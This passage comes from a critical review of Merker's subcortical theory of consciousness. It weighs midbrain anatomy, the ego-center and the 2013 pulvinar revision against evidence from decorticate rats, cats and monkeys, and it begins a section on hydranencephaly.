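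The argument shows that a reduction has to happen, but it gives weaker support for where it happens. Nerve fibers can run through a narrow place without connecting to anything there. Merker acknowledges that the motor cortex connects directly to motor neurons in the lower brainstem and spinal cord. In 2013 he also notes that the cortical areas controlling gaze send some fibers past the midbrain to the nuclei that help move the eyes and head. He points out that many other inputs reach the same motor neurons, so the cortex never controls them alone. That's true, but it doesn't establish that the midbrain has final control, which would require evidence about how the midbrain's connections work.

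The connections do fit the selection triangle quite well.

| What has to be settled | Main structures | How they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Which target | Superior colliculus | Maps from several senses lie on top of one another and feed into circuits that turn the eyes, head and body |
| Which action | Basal ganglia, through the substantia nigra | Fibers from the substantia nigra end in the middle layers of the colliculus |
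| Which need | Hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray | The hypothalamus sends fibers to the middle and deep layers of the colliculus, and the periaqueductal gray exchanges signals with the deep layers |

All three meet in the small region between the roof of the midbrain and the aqueduct, the fluid-filled channel that runs through it. According to the 2013 paper, the colliculus in the cat also receives fibers from more than 40 nuclei below the cortex and over 25 cortical areas. The periaqueductal gray is organized partly by situation, with different columns of cells for pain that an animal can escape and pain that it can't.

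Merker says this region has the connections the triangle requires, and proposes that it uses them that way. Anatomists could confirm every connection in the table without confirming the proposal. A better test would be to vary an animal's needs and body position independently and see whether activity in the colliculus follows the value of the combination.

### The zona incerta as arbiter

Merker chose the zona incerta as arbiter because of its wiring. It has direct connections, many of them two-way, with structures all along the brain and spinal cord, and its parts inhibit one another.

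Merker argues that this combination is efficient. If each of *n* structures had its own connection to every other, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If they all connected to a central hub in both directions, it would need only 2*n*. For 50 structures, that is 2,450 connections without the hub and 100 with it. Long fibers also take more resources than the short ones inside the hub. The parts of the hub can then suppress one another until one dominates, and an inhibitory pathway can pass the result to the colliculus. The zona incerta also inhibits parts of the thalamus that the colliculus excites, so the two structures appear to compete for influence over the cortex.

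Merker also wonders whether the zona incerta might supply the origin of the coordinate system used for orienting, which would put the decision-maker at the animal's point of view. He says this must remain speculative without further evidence.

The hub argument is also incomplete. The zona incerta's efficient wiring would make it a good place for a competition, but that wiring would be just as useful for setting the general level of activity in 50 structures. Rats with lesions there show no obvious deficits. Merker expected this, because an animal without a working zona incerta could still act but would divide its effort less well. He makes a similar prediction about the colliculus. These predictions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute by damaging these structures, unless researchers measure something more specific than whether the animal can get around. They could, for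 example, repeatedly change how thirsty a rat is and how far it has to go for water. If the theory is right, a rat with a damaged zona incerta should adjust its choices less well than an intact one.

### Do the basal ganglia already do the selecting?

Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, who build computer models of action selection, disputed Merker's division of labor in their commentary on his paper. Cells in the substantia nigra constantly inhibit the colliculus, which can trigger an orienting movement only when the basal ganglia release it from this inhibition. Prescott and Humphries concluded that the colliculus is one of many systems competing to control the body, and that the basal ganglia are the main mechanism for selecting among them.

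Merker answers this kind of objection by arguing that the input from the substantia nigra, though powerful, does not fully explain how the colliculus selects targets. He adds that the colliculus has too many other inputs for any one to control it alone. His 2013 paper lists several other sources of inhibition, including the zona incerta, and describes the colliculus as the place where competition for the next shift of gaze is finally settled.

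This answers the claim that the colliculus passively carries out decisions made elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out that the basal ganglia can block movements. That would give them a lot of power over which movements happen, even if the movements are initially selected elsewhere. The basal ganglia may mostly determine when a movement can happen and what kind it will be, while the colliculus determines where it will go. In that case, no single structure is the arbiter.

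The more serious problem for Merker is that standard models of the basal ganglia don't contain a body in a world. They compare the strengths of competing requests and let the strongest through. If that produces sensible behavior, an animal could solve much of the selection problem without the format that Merker identifies with experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a related concern in his commentary on Merker, noting that models of the basal ganglia and of a nearby brainstem system tend to keep the competing streams apart. His own approach to consciousness requires a system whose parts are both specialized and well integrated. He suspected that the midbrain system alone would fall short on this measure, though nobody had yet built a model to test this.

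Seth also questioned Merker's view that the function of consciousness doesn't depend on how sophisticated its contents are. A more detailed scene lets an animal tell more situations apart, and so choose better. Both could be right, since a crude scene may already be useful and a detailed one more so. But if most of the benefit comes from the detail, the cortex accounts for more of what consciousness does for a mammal than Merker suggests.

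### The point from which things are seen

Any map of directions needs an origin. Merker places the origin of the brain's model inside the head of the modeled body, near its eyes, and calls it the ego-center.

This location makes the corrections easier. Eyes and heads mostly rotate, so the brain can describe a target by two angles, one horizontal and one vertical. If the eyes turn 20 degrees to the right, every target shifts about 20 degrees to the left relative to the eyes, and the brain can cancel the shift with a single adjustment. This is only approximate, particularly for nearby objects, because the eyes are not exactly at the point around which the head turns. If the origin were in a foot, the same eye movement would require much more complicated geometry.

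People can locate their own visual ego-center with a method that the physiologist Ewald Hering developed in the 19th century. They look at a distant point and line up pins with it, then do the same for a few other points. When the lines are extended back toward the person, they meet at a single place, even though people have two eyes. Merker says this place lies in the midline of the head, about four to five centimeters behind the bridge of the nose. Other senses seem to share it. In complete darkness, someone who is touched lightly on a finger feels the touch in the finger, at the end of their arm, in the same direction in which they would see the finger if the lights were on.

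We seem to look out from a point in the middle of the head, and Merker thinks this shows that the body we experience is a model. If we were literally looking out from there, we would see the inside of our own skull. Instead, we see the world through what seems to be an opening where the upper face should be. He describes the opening as a convenient fiction that lets the brain fit the visual world and the visible body together.

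The observation supports less than he needs. It suggests that the brain constructs the experienced viewpoint, since there is no eye at that location. But most neuroscientists would agree that the brain constructs what we see, including those who think the cortex does it. So the empty opening is evidence for some kind of model, but we can infer little from it about where in the brain the model is.

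Merker thinks the ego-center also explains why people can't observe the self that does the observing. He invites the reader to follow their line of sight backward, from a distant object toward their own eyes. They may notice the blurry edge of an eye socket on the way, but they find nothing at the origin. If they continue in their imagination to the back of the head, they are moving away from themselves again. According to Merker, David Hume found only perceptions when he looked inward for a self because the self was the place he was looking from.

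A person can't perceive their own viewpoint as an object in the scene. To experience something as an object is to experience it in some direction and at some distance from the viewpoint, and the viewpoint is at zero distance and in no direction from itself. A mirror doesn't help, because the face in the mirror is another object seen from the viewpoint. A person can still think about their viewpoint or measure where it is, as with Hering's pins.

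This neatly explains a real feature of experience, but it also applies to every camera. A photograph implies a viewpoint that never appears in the picture, yet nobody concludes that the camera has a self. A viewpoint in this geometric sense may be necessary for experience like ours, but it can't be sufficient.

Some commentators gave the ego-center a richer meaning than Merker did. The psychiatrist Georg Northoff argued in response to Merker that experience includes a basic awareness of oneself, because things feel relevant to people even when they aren't thinking about themselves. He identified the ego-center with this awareness. For Merker, the ego-center is a point of origin that need not involve any image, thought or knowledge of a self.

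### Why needs would have to be felt

Merker's best example of how something enters consciousness is breathing. People usually breathe without noticing. As long as the levels of gases in the blood stay within their normal range, the brainstem adjusts the rhythm automatically. When the levels go too far out of range, the person feels overwhelming panic.

In terms of the selection triangle, normal breathing doesn't require any decision about the outside world, but suffocation does. The person may need to clear something from their throat or climb out of a pit filled with carbon dioxide, and everything else they were doing has to wait. The need for air now affects the choice of a target and an action, and Merker says that this is why it becomes conscious. The example also supports his view that experience needn't have anything to do with intelligence, since gasping for air requires almost none.

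Some needs stay largely out of consciousness even when they call for an urgent decision. Pilots who lose their oxygen supply at high altitude must act quickly, but they often feel fine until they pass out, because the feeling of suffocation depends mainly on rising carbon dioxide. Merker could reply that evolution had little reason to provide a better alarm for high altitude. That seems right, but it means that a need's relevance to a decision is not enough to make it conscious, because the brain also needs a signal it can use.

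The affective neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who supported Merker's general position, thought that feelings were more fundamental than this account makes them. He pictured the core of the upper brainstem as concentric rings, with detectors of bodily needs in the center, emotional systems around them, and systems for perceiving and acting on the outside world in the outer ring. He suspected that the inner rings evolved first and might be enough for some experience by themselves. He noted that damage to the periaqueductal gray and nearby tissue impairs consciousness more than comparable damage to the surrounding areas that handle information from outside.

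If Panksepp is right, an animal could feel pain or hunger without experiencing a world around it, and the selection triangle would describe a later and richer kind of consciousness. Merker's theory implies that feelings are conscious because of their part in the triangle. Panksepp and Merker agree on which region of the brain matters but could disagree about an animal that has lost its colliculus and kept its periaqueductal gray.

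### Why this format would be felt at all

Suppose the midbrain does contain a model of a body in a world, with a viewpoint and a set of priorities, and uses it to decide what to do next. Someone could still ask why all this doesn't happen without any experience. The panic of suffocation makes a person drop everything else, but an unfelt signal could have had the same effect. Natural selection can only favor what an animal does, so it would not have favored one over the other.

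Some theories list the functions of consciousness, and *Why subjective consciousness?* asks whether brains could perform those functions without any subjective experience. It presents Merker's 2005 paper as an answer, because the paper identifies a task specifically for subjective consciousness. But that task is to provide a stable world for action, and one can also ask whether brains could do that without subjective experience.

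Merker's real answer is that having such a model is the same thing as being conscious, so the brain doesn't have to add a feeling to it. Similarly, once someone knows that water is H2O, it makes little sense to ask why H2O is accompanied by water. If Merker has found an identity of this kind, he doesn't need to explain how the model gives rise to experience.

Chemists accept that water is H2O because it explains so much about water, such as why it boils at a high temperature and why ice floats. Merker's identity explains why experience has a viewpoint, why the body appears inside the world, why the scene is stable and why needs affect how everything is experienced. It doesn't explain why pain hurts or why red looks the way it does. The match in structure is some evidence that this kind of model is involved in consciousness. It is much weaker evidence that any brain with such a model is conscious,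 which is the claim Merker needs to argue that a brain without a cortex can be conscious. Most rival theories have the same difficulty. Someone who says that experience is a certain kind of activity in the cortex also has to explain why that activity should feel like anything.

### The 2013 version

Merker's later work changes where human experience is supposed to happen. By 2013 he was arguing that the cortex deals mostly in probabilities and that a structure below it converts these into one definite picture. The cortex is a bit like a weather forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain, when someone about to leave the house has to either take an umbrella or not. Merker proposed that we experience the brain's single best overall estimate of its present situation, and that the unsettled possibilities stay unconscious.

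Merker searched for the site of this estimate by elimination. It had to lie between the cortex and the lower edge of the midbrain, belong to the system that controls gaze, and receive output from cells in layer V of the cortex, which send long fibers to the rest of the brain. It could be fairly small. A black-and-white image from one eye, at the full sharpness of human vision, needs only about 164,000 picture elements, because vision is sharp only near the center. Extrapolating roughly, Merker thought a few million cells could hold everything a person senses at one moment, and he estimated that the human colliculus has about five million.

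Yet Merker concluded that there were good reasons to discount the colliculus as the place where our sensory experience happens. Human visual experience is full of color, but cells in the colliculus respond to colored patches without distinguishing between the colors. They also lose much of the information about the orientation of edges that the cortex sends them, and their role in representing depth is uncertain.

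Merker chose the dorsal part of the pulvinar instead, a large group of nuclei at the back of the thalamus. The dorsal part exchanges signals with many of the higher cortical areas and receives signals from the colliculus. Unusually for the thalamus, it has inhibitory cells with long branches that could let the inputs from different cortical areas constrain one another. Merker says this anatomy fits his conjecture but doesn't prove it, and that the detailed connections of those cells were still unknown.

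The colliculus remains in the theory as the "pivot", Merker's term. It selects where the gaze goes next, and the constant movements it triggers all start from the same implied point. The cortex can locate that point from these movements, and the estimate in the pulvinar then includes it as a viewpoint. The colliculus itself lies outside experience, which Merker thinks is fitting because people are unaware of the split-second decisions that direct their gaze.

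The dorsal pulvinar is below the cortex in the ordinary anatomical sense, so Merker could still call his theory subcortical. But it belongs to the dorsal thalamus, which he counted as "cortex" in 2007, so by his earlier definition he now places human sensory experience in the thalamocortical complex. This matters a great deal for the original argument, because removing an animal's cortex usually causes much of the dorsal thalamus to degenerate too. The animal would then lose the structure that holds the contents of experience in the 2013 account.

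Merker doesn't withdraw the stronger claim that the upper brainstem can support experience by itself. The 2013 paper is about ordinary human perception, and its reasons for rejecting the colliculus concern color and fine detail, which simpler experience might not have. Perhaps a fish has its experiences in the roof of its midbrain, and mammals have theirs in the pulvinar. But Merker would then need to explain how experience moved during evolution, and whether it can move back when a mammal loses its cortex.

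The weaker claim, that the midbrain helps constitute ordinary human experience, also becomes less certain. If the cortex learns where the viewpoint is from a lifetime of eye movements, it could need the colliculus only while it is learning. Merker thinks the colliculus remains part of the mechanism and continues to contribute signals directly. Studying someone who lost the colliculus as an adult would help test this, since they might keep a normal viewpoint on the world but become worse at choosing where to look.

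### A mathematical version of the viewpoint

Merker describes the viewpoint mostly in words and diagrams. In 2017 David Rudrauf, Kenneth Williford and colleagues proposed a mathematical theory, the projective consciousness model, in which the viewpoint is also central. It uses projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective.

The basic operation is to divide by distance. If a tree has height *h* and stands at distance *z* from the viewpoint, its height in the image is proportional to *h*/*z*. A two-meter tree gets a value of 0.2 at ten meters and 0.1 at twenty. Parallel rails meet at the horizon in the image because the gap between them also shrinks toward zero. A projective space built around a viewpoint has a privileged point, unlike an ordinary map, whose scale is the same everywhere. Moving the viewpoint transforms everything else by an exact mathematical rule.

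In the model, an agent uses a space of this kind to represent its surroundings and to choose what to do, partly by comparing how things would look from different positions. This goes beyond Merker's basic simulation because the agent has to imagine being in positions it doesn't occupy. The model also makes the theory easier to test. For example, Rudrauf, Williford and a colleague have used it to explain why the moon looks larger near the horizon. The model concerns the form of experience, and it could be true whether the midbrain, the pulvinar or the cortex does the calculation.

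Merker, Williford and Rudrauf later criticized integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how far a system works as a unified whole. They objected that the theory would make some electrical power grids conscious. Their own emphasis on perspective is open to a similar objection, because video game software also uses projective geometry to show a world from a single point of view. They can answer that the software has no needs and doesn't use the picture it draws to make choices. That distinction is fair, but it relies on the selection triangle rather than on the geometry.

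## Experiments on animals whose cortex was removed

If Merker is right about the upper brainstem, an animal that loses its cortex should still be able to pursue food, safety and mates to some extent. Physiologists had been removing the cortex from animals since the 19th century, usually to find out what the cortex does. Many of their rats and cats could still walk, groom, fight, play, mate and raise young.

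Merker concludes that the mechanisms that motivate and guide these behaviors must be in the remaining parts of the brain. This is hard to dispute, but the remaining parts differ a lot between studies and usually include more than what he calls the upper brainstem.

### The first experiments

In the 1860s the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the forebrain from frogs. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) report in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that the frogs sat motionless for long periods and ignored prey even when starving, so Goltz had to force-feed them. He concluded that the forebrain does the frog's mental work. Two decades later Max Schrader took more care to spare the thalamus, and his frogs caught flies by themselves.

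One of Goltz's dogs lived for 18 months after he had removed almost all of its cerebral hemispheres in several operations. It slept, woke and paced around, growled and snapped when someone lifted it, and spat out meat soaked in bitter quinine. But the people who looked after it had to put food against its muzzle, and it never seemed to recognize them.

In the 1920s the American physiologist Philip Bard cut through the brains of cats at different levels. A cat that had lost everything in front of the hypothalamus would arch its back, hiss and strike out at a light touch. If Bard also removed the hypothalamus, the cat showed only fragments of this display. Physiologists called the display "sham rage" because they doubted that the cat felt angry. In 1937 Bard and David Rioch described four cats that lived for a long time without a neocortex and some other parts of the forebrain. Merker cites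 them as part of the evidence that cats can move purposefully and orient themselves without a cortex.

Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, write that animals without a neocortex are more emotional than normal, and that stimulating certain areas below the cortex still rewards them. The first claim is too general, because when Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex from cats in the late 1940s, the cats became unusually placid. They became ferocious after also losing some of the older cortex and the amygdala. The effect also varies by emotion. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, notes that animals decorticated as adults show fear and anger, but that most reports say they no longer express joy.

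### Four operations that are easy to confuse

The cortex includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, and the areas that process smell. It is part of the telencephalon, which also includes the basal ganglia and the amygdala. Researchers have called animals "decorticate" whether they lost only the neocortex or much more.

| Operation | What the animal loses | What is still connected above the midbrain |
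|---|---|---|
| Removal of the neocortex | The neocortex | Hippocampus, olfactory cortex, amygdala, basal ganglia, hypothalamus, parts of the thalamus |
| Removal of all cortex | The neocortex, hippocampus and olfactory cortex | Basal ganglia, hypothalamus, parts of the thalamus |
| Removal of the telencephalon | Everything in the hemispheres | Hypothalamus and parts of the thalamus |
| Decerebration at the midbrain | Any influence from the hemispheres or the diencephalon | Nothing |

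Much of the thalamus degenerates once the cortex is gone, so it is only partly intact in the first three cases. This additional damage to the thalamocortical complex makes these animals more useful for testing Merker's theory.

Whether a behavior survives can depend on what other tissue is lost along with the neocortex. In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and a colleague reported that hamsters without a neocortex from birth grew up to play and care for their young. Hamsters that had also lost the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, and part of the hippocampus did not develop play and were worse mothers.

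Removing the telencephalon comes closest to isolating Merker's core system, since it takes away the basal ganglia but leaves the midbrain and the hypothalamus, but the results are less impressive. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren compared rats with this lesion, which they called "thalamic," with decerebrate rats. The thalamic rats could do several things that the decerebrate rats could not, or did differently. But their grooming was misdirected and ineffective, while the decerebrate rats kept their fur in good condition even though they hardly moved around. So a rat with more of its brain left can do worse at a particular task, perhaps because the remaining parts no longer work together properly. Grill and Norgren did not think that any single mechanism explained the whole pattern.

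Joseph Huston and his colleagues taught rats without a telencephalon to make a simple movement, such as raising the head, by stimulating the hypothalamus whenever the rats made it. This work, which Huston and Carlos Tomaz discussed in a 1986 review, shows that reward can change behavior without the cortex or the basal ganglia. Raising a litter is much more complex, though, and the rats that did so still had their basal ganglia.

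Merker acknowledges that some behavior of decorticate animals depends on the basal ganglia, but he credits their basic abilities to the upper brainstem. The animals with the most lifelike behavior had kept much more of the brain than the upper brainstem, which is a problem for his strong claim.

### What rats can do without a cortex

Merker takes most of his description of decorticate rats from a 1990 review by Ian Whishaw, who spent years studying them with Bryan Kolb. After the rats recover from surgery, a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage, but an experienced one could pick them out by their posture, movement and appearance. Some of the evidence concerns rats that had lost the hippocampus as well as the neocortex.

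| Behavior | What remains | What is lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and movement | Standing, rearing, climbing, hanging from bars, swimming, normal sleeping positions | Some skilled movements |
| Grooming | The overall pattern | Some of the skill, although it can improve with practice |
| Play | Playful attack and defense | Some of the normal tactics |
| Mating | Successful mating by either sex with a normal partner | Some parts are missing and others are abnormal |
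| Maternal care | Females operated on as newborns can raise pups to maturity | Their care is deficient in some respects |
| Learning | Simple associations and several standard tests | More complex tasks |
| Hoarding food | Little reported | Clear deficits |

Life in a laboratory cage is easy for a rat because food is always in the same spot, there are no predators, and the rat doesn't have to plan for winter. The damage to hoarding is notable because few other behaviors on the list prepare for the future. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that rats with almost no neocortex feed, groom, swim and fight, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

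Other rats can also supply some of the organization that a decorticate rat's behavior lacks. In Whishaw and Kolb's *The mating movements of male decorticate rats* (1985), many features of the males' copulation were normal, but their success depended heavily on the female controlling the approaches. Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982) found in *Neonatal Decortication and Adult Female Sexual Behavior* that females that had lost their cortex as newborns still showed lordosis, the arched posture that allows a male to mount. Lordosis is a fairly stereotyped response, so it is weaker evidence of flexible behavior than the word "mating" might suggest.

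Play is a more demanding test because each rat has to respond to an unpredictable partner. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and later paired them with each other or with normal rats. In play fighting, one rat tries to reach the back of the other's neck, and the other defends itself. If the defender rolls onto its back, the attacker pins it. The rats without a cortex attacked and defended themselves about as readily as normal rats, but they rolled over less, so there were fewer pins. Panksepp and colleagues (1994) studied the same question in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*. Coppola summarizes the evidence as showing essentially normal play with minor differences. That seems fair if it refers to the rats' motivation to play, but they didn't play in quite the same way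 because their defensive tactics differed.

Sattin and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist David Oakley trained normal rats and rats with 98.8 percent of the neocortex removed to run through an apparatus for food. The two groups needed about the same number of trials to learn the task. The doors to the food looked identical at this stage, so the rats had to learn what to do but not how to tell two patterns apart. Merker cites a 1983 publication by Oakley for the broader claim that decorticate rats do as well as normal ones on a number of learning tests. Removing the cortex impairs more complicated kinds of learning more severely.

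Oakley's rats had lost 98.8 percent of their neocortex, so a little remained. It's unlikely that this 1.2 percent, cut off from most of the areas it normally connects with, was performing the functions of the rest.

### Cats without a cortex from infancy

Bjursten and colleagues removed the cortex from both sides of the brain in newborn kittens and watched them grow up (*Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, 1976). As adults, the cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately. Females mated and cared for their young. The cats used sight and touch to find their way around, and two learned a visual discrimination in a T-maze, where the animal has to choose between two arms.

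Coppola reports that decorticate kittens are indistinguishable from other kittens for the first month, then increasingly differ, mostly in social behavior. A newborn kitten's cortex is immature, so it may not contribute much to what the kitten does. If so, we can infer little from normal behavior in the first few weeks about what an adult cat can do without a cortex. The adult decorticate cats are much better evidence, and they could still do a lot.

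### The dispute over Woods's rats

Key and colleagues think Merker's 2007 paper has a serious weakness in its use of a 1964 study by the physiologist J. W. Woods. They say Merker based his case partly on Woods's "decorticate" rats, but later reported that these rats had been mesencephalic, meaning that they had no functioning brain above the midbrain. According to them, he then inferred that the midbrain is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

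Key and colleagues are right that Woods's rats were decerebrate. He titled his paper *Behavior of chronic decerebrate rats*. The rats could right themselves, walk and groom, but they had to be tube-fed. Merker's paper, by contrast, describes animals whose cortex had been surgically removed, and decorticate rats can generally feed themselves.

However, Merker cites Woods only once in that passage, next to Whishaw, to support the statement that rodents are the best-studied decorticate animals. He says that his description relies on Whishaw's study and on other sources that he names, and he doesn't attribute any behavior to Woods's rats. The citation is misleading, but deleting it wouldn't change his account of what decorticate rats can do, and his 2007 argument doesn't depend on it.

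The two kinds of rat also support different conclusions. Woods's rats had less brain left, so anything they could do required only the midbrain and the structures below it. But they could do less, and most of it was closer to reflex. Experiments on them also couldn't test Merker's full system, which includes the hypothalamus and the zona incerta, because a cut through the midbrain separates both from the animal's behavior. If Merker later used these rats to argue that the midbrain alone is sufficient for consciousness, he was basing a bolder claim on less capable animals.

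### Does it matter how old the animal is?

Young brains can often reorganize after an injury. If a decorticate animal functions well only because other structures took over the cortex's functions while the animal was growing up, its behavior doesn't show what those structures do in an ordinary brain. Removing the cortex from adults mostly avoids this problem.

Kolb and Whishaw reported in 1981 that rats had comparable losses in learned and species-typical behavior whether their cortex was removed in infancy or in adulthood. Coppola reaches a similar conclusion about rats and cats, but adds that animals operated on as newborns do better at some things, including maternal care. Cats that lose their cortex as adults also have worse vision than cats that lose it early.

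In *Recovery of function after neonatal or adult hemispherectomy in cats*, Villablanca, Burgess and Olmstead (1986) compared the ages more systematically, in cats with half as much damage. They removed the left half of the telencephalon from 12 newborn kittens and 14 adults, then gave them 16 neurological and behavioral tests, waiting at least five months after the operation to test the adults. The cats operated on as newborns recovered better. All the cats still had a right hemisphere, so those operated on as newborns may simply have been better at using it.

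Brain reorganization early in life helps decorticate animals function, but it can't explain everything they do. Rats and cats whose cortex was removed in adulthood can still eat, show fear and anger, mate and learn some associations.

### Monkeys lose more

*What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* contrasts rats, whose behavior changes remarkably little when their cortex is removed, with people, in whom severe damage to the cortex destroys the signs of awareness. Primates rely on the cortex much more than rodents do. Experiments on monkeys might show whether the rodent results apply to people, but very few have been done, and the monkeys usually died before they could recover.

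Johann Paul Karplus and Alois Kreidl published the most informative series in 1914. They removed one hemisphere, then the other in a later operation. Coppola, who worked from a translation, counts seven monkeys that survived for more than a day after the second operation. Most were at their best the next day and then got worse. They slept and woke, and when awake they sometimes responded to sounds, lights or touch. They gave what Karplus and Kreidl called "cries of pain," often without facial expression.

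A few did much better. One pulled itself up by the bars of the cage, took off a cotton bandage and swallowed food. Another lived for 26 days. It walked, hopped, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call, and was getting stronger until it developed dysentery. At autopsy, Karplus and Kreidl sometimes found small pieces of cortex remaining, and in at least one animal they had also removed part of the basal ganglia. They declined to draw a general conclusion because none of the monkeys had recovered as fully as it might have.

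In the 1950s Ann Travis and Clinton Woolsey removed the neocortex of two adult macaques in stages. One could right itself and walk without help, though it was blind and moved with some caution. Margaret Kennard's decorticate infant monkeys startled and made appropriate sounds when something hurt them, but they didn't live long.

In these studies, monkeys without a cortex could do more than lie still and breathe, but they showed a much narrower range of behavior than rats and cats without one. Because the monkeys were so ill, it's hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the missing cortex and how much to the operation.

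Key and colleagues describe another experiment that shows how dependent monkeys are on their cortex. Surgeons removed large areas of the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex but spared the visual cortex. The monkeys immediately went blind, as far as anyone could tell from their behavior, but began to recover some sight within months. When the surgeons extended the removal to the lower part of the frontal cortex, the blindness was permanent. The surgeons hadn't targeted the superior colliculus, but it evidently couldn't guide the monkeys by sight. Decorticate cats, by contrast, can use vision to get around.

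Coppola mentions that macaques with damage to both sides of the hypothalamus, by contrast, became persistently drowsy and showed little or no emotional behavior. That fits Merker's view that motivation depends on this region, but it doesn't show that the region can produce motivation alone.

### Could the brainstem be intact but disabled?

Merker attributes the vegetative state in adults to the brainstem failing when it suddenly loses its input from the cortex. The same failure could explain why monkeys do so badly without a cortex. Neurologists call this kind of remote effect diaschisis.

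There is some direct evidence that structures below the cortex change after its removal, so a structure that looks intact may not be working normally. Villablanca and Marcus, in *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats without neocortex and striatum*, mention an earlier study with electrodes in the thalamus of cats that had lost the whole neocortex. From the day after the operation, and for months afterward, the thalamus showed the same weak, fast activity whatever the cat was doing. Researchers have also found dead cells below the cortex at autopsy, and the pattern differed between rats operated on as newborns and rats operated on as adults.

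The explanation also fits the overall pattern, but so does the corticocentric view. If the explanation is right, the brainstem should be more vulnerable in species with more cortex, and an animal that never had a working cortex should depend on it less. On the corticocentric view, if the cortex carries out more of the brain's functions in a monkey than in a rat, and more in an adult than in an infant, then a monkey that loses it as an adult will be worst off, even if its brainstem works perfectly.

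Adult rats are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Merker's explanation, because they also lose the cortex's input to the brainstem suddenly and still do quite well. He has to say that the primate brainstem depends more on the cortex than the rat's does. This is plausible, but without an independent measure of that dependence, he could use it to explain away almost any failure.

Helping the brainstem recover without restoring the cortex would separate the two views. In cats, an additional injury to the midbrain can restore some of the sight lost to cortical damage, which suggests that at least part of the original blindness came from a suppressed colliculus. Nobody has done the equivalent for the broader loss of behavior in decorticate monkeys. For now, Merker's explanation shows only that a monkey's brainstem may have been capable of more than its poor performance suggests, without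 providing evidence that it was.

### Reflex, habit and goal-directed action

If an animal can still do something after its cortex is removed, the experiment can show that the remaining tissue is sufficient for that behavior. A normal animal may still use its cortex for the same task. Tissue that is sufficient for a behavior also may not be sufficient for experience. But a flexible choice, unlike a fixed reflex, would at least resemble the decisions that Merker thinks experience is for.

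The learning experiments show that decorticate animals have more than fixed reflexes. Even some rats without a telencephalon can learn to raise their heads for a pulse of current in the hypothalamus, which no rat does by inborn reflex, so their behavior depends on its consequences. It could still be a habit, in which reward has strengthened a movement without the rat representing what the movement will bring.

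Psychologists can separate habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the reward. They first teach a rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they either let the rat eat as much of that food as it wants or make the rat ill after it eats the food. They then return the lever but deliver no food. A rat that now presses less must be using what it knows about the outcome, since it hasn't had a chance to learn that pressing leads to something it no longer wants. A rat that presses as much as before is probably acting out of habit.

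This test came into use around 1980, after most of the decortication studies. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that rats with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. That suggests a rat with no cortex would fail the test too, but it's not certain, because a damaged cortex can interfere with behavior in ways that a missing one can't.

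Grill and Norgren put sweet liquid directly into the mouths of decerebrate rats. The rats swallowed less when they were full, so their response changed with their needs. However, they didn't learn to reject a taste that the experimenters had paired with illness, which normal rats learn to do after one or two bad experiences. Adjusting behavior to a present need apparently requires less of the brain than remembering a food's past effects.

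Whishaw and Kolb came closer to testing flexible action in 1984, when they trained decorticate rats to escape from a pool by finding a platform. The rats could learn to swim to a platform they could see, but they couldn't learn the location of one hidden just below the surface. A normal rat uses landmarks around the room to learn this location, and can then swim there from anywhere in the pool, even along a route it has never taken.

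Merker can accept this result, because his model covers only the animal's present situation. But the result weakens the impression that decorticate rats pursue goals as normal rats do. Much of their behavior may consist of approaching or avoiding whatever is in front of them, with hunger, fear and other needs affecting which they do.

The evidence on pain has a similar gap. A normal rat with an injured paw will move to a brightly lit area, which rats dislike, if someone keeps touching the paw while the rat is in the dark. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex are less willing to make this trade, although they pull the paw away just as readily. Pulling the paw away shows only that the rat detects the touch, while moving to the light shows that it will give up something to avoid being touched. Researchers could test whether a rat without a cortex ever makes this trade.

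A fair test of Merker's theory would keep food and water in plain view, so that rats didn't have to remember where they were. Researchers could vary the rats' needs and their distances from the food and water, and test both rats without a cortex and rats without a telencephalon. If the rats without a telencephalon could weigh both needs against both distances, that would be much better evidence for the selection triangle than another list of surviving behaviors. If only the rats without a cortex, which keep their basal ganglia, could do it, Merker would have put the system in the wrong place.

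## Case reports and direct observation of children with hydranencephaly

The decorticate monkeys were too ill to show how well the results from rats and cats apply to primates. Children with hydranencephaly provide some of the missing evidence, because some of them live for years and their caregivers observe them daily. This evidence is hard to interpret because an illness or accident before birth destroyed the children's cortex, usually incompletely, and may have damaged other parts of the brain too.

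### The condition

In hydranencephaly the hemispheres begin to form and then die. *Fetal MRI of the supratentorial brain abnormalities* describes how the tissue liquefies, mainly in the area supplied by the arteries at the front of the brain, and thin-walled sacs of fluid take its place. The falx, a sheet of membrane between the hemispheres, usually remains.

Doctors have most often blamed hydranencephaly on a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, which supply the part of the brain that is lost. Ronald Myers tested this idea by tying off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetal monkeys, then returning the fetuses to the womb. According to *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*, the monkeys had hydranencephaly at birth, and the damage was worse when he had operated earlier. *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn* lists other possible causes, including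 infections such as toxoplasmosis and cytomegalovirus, and toxic substances such as cocaine.

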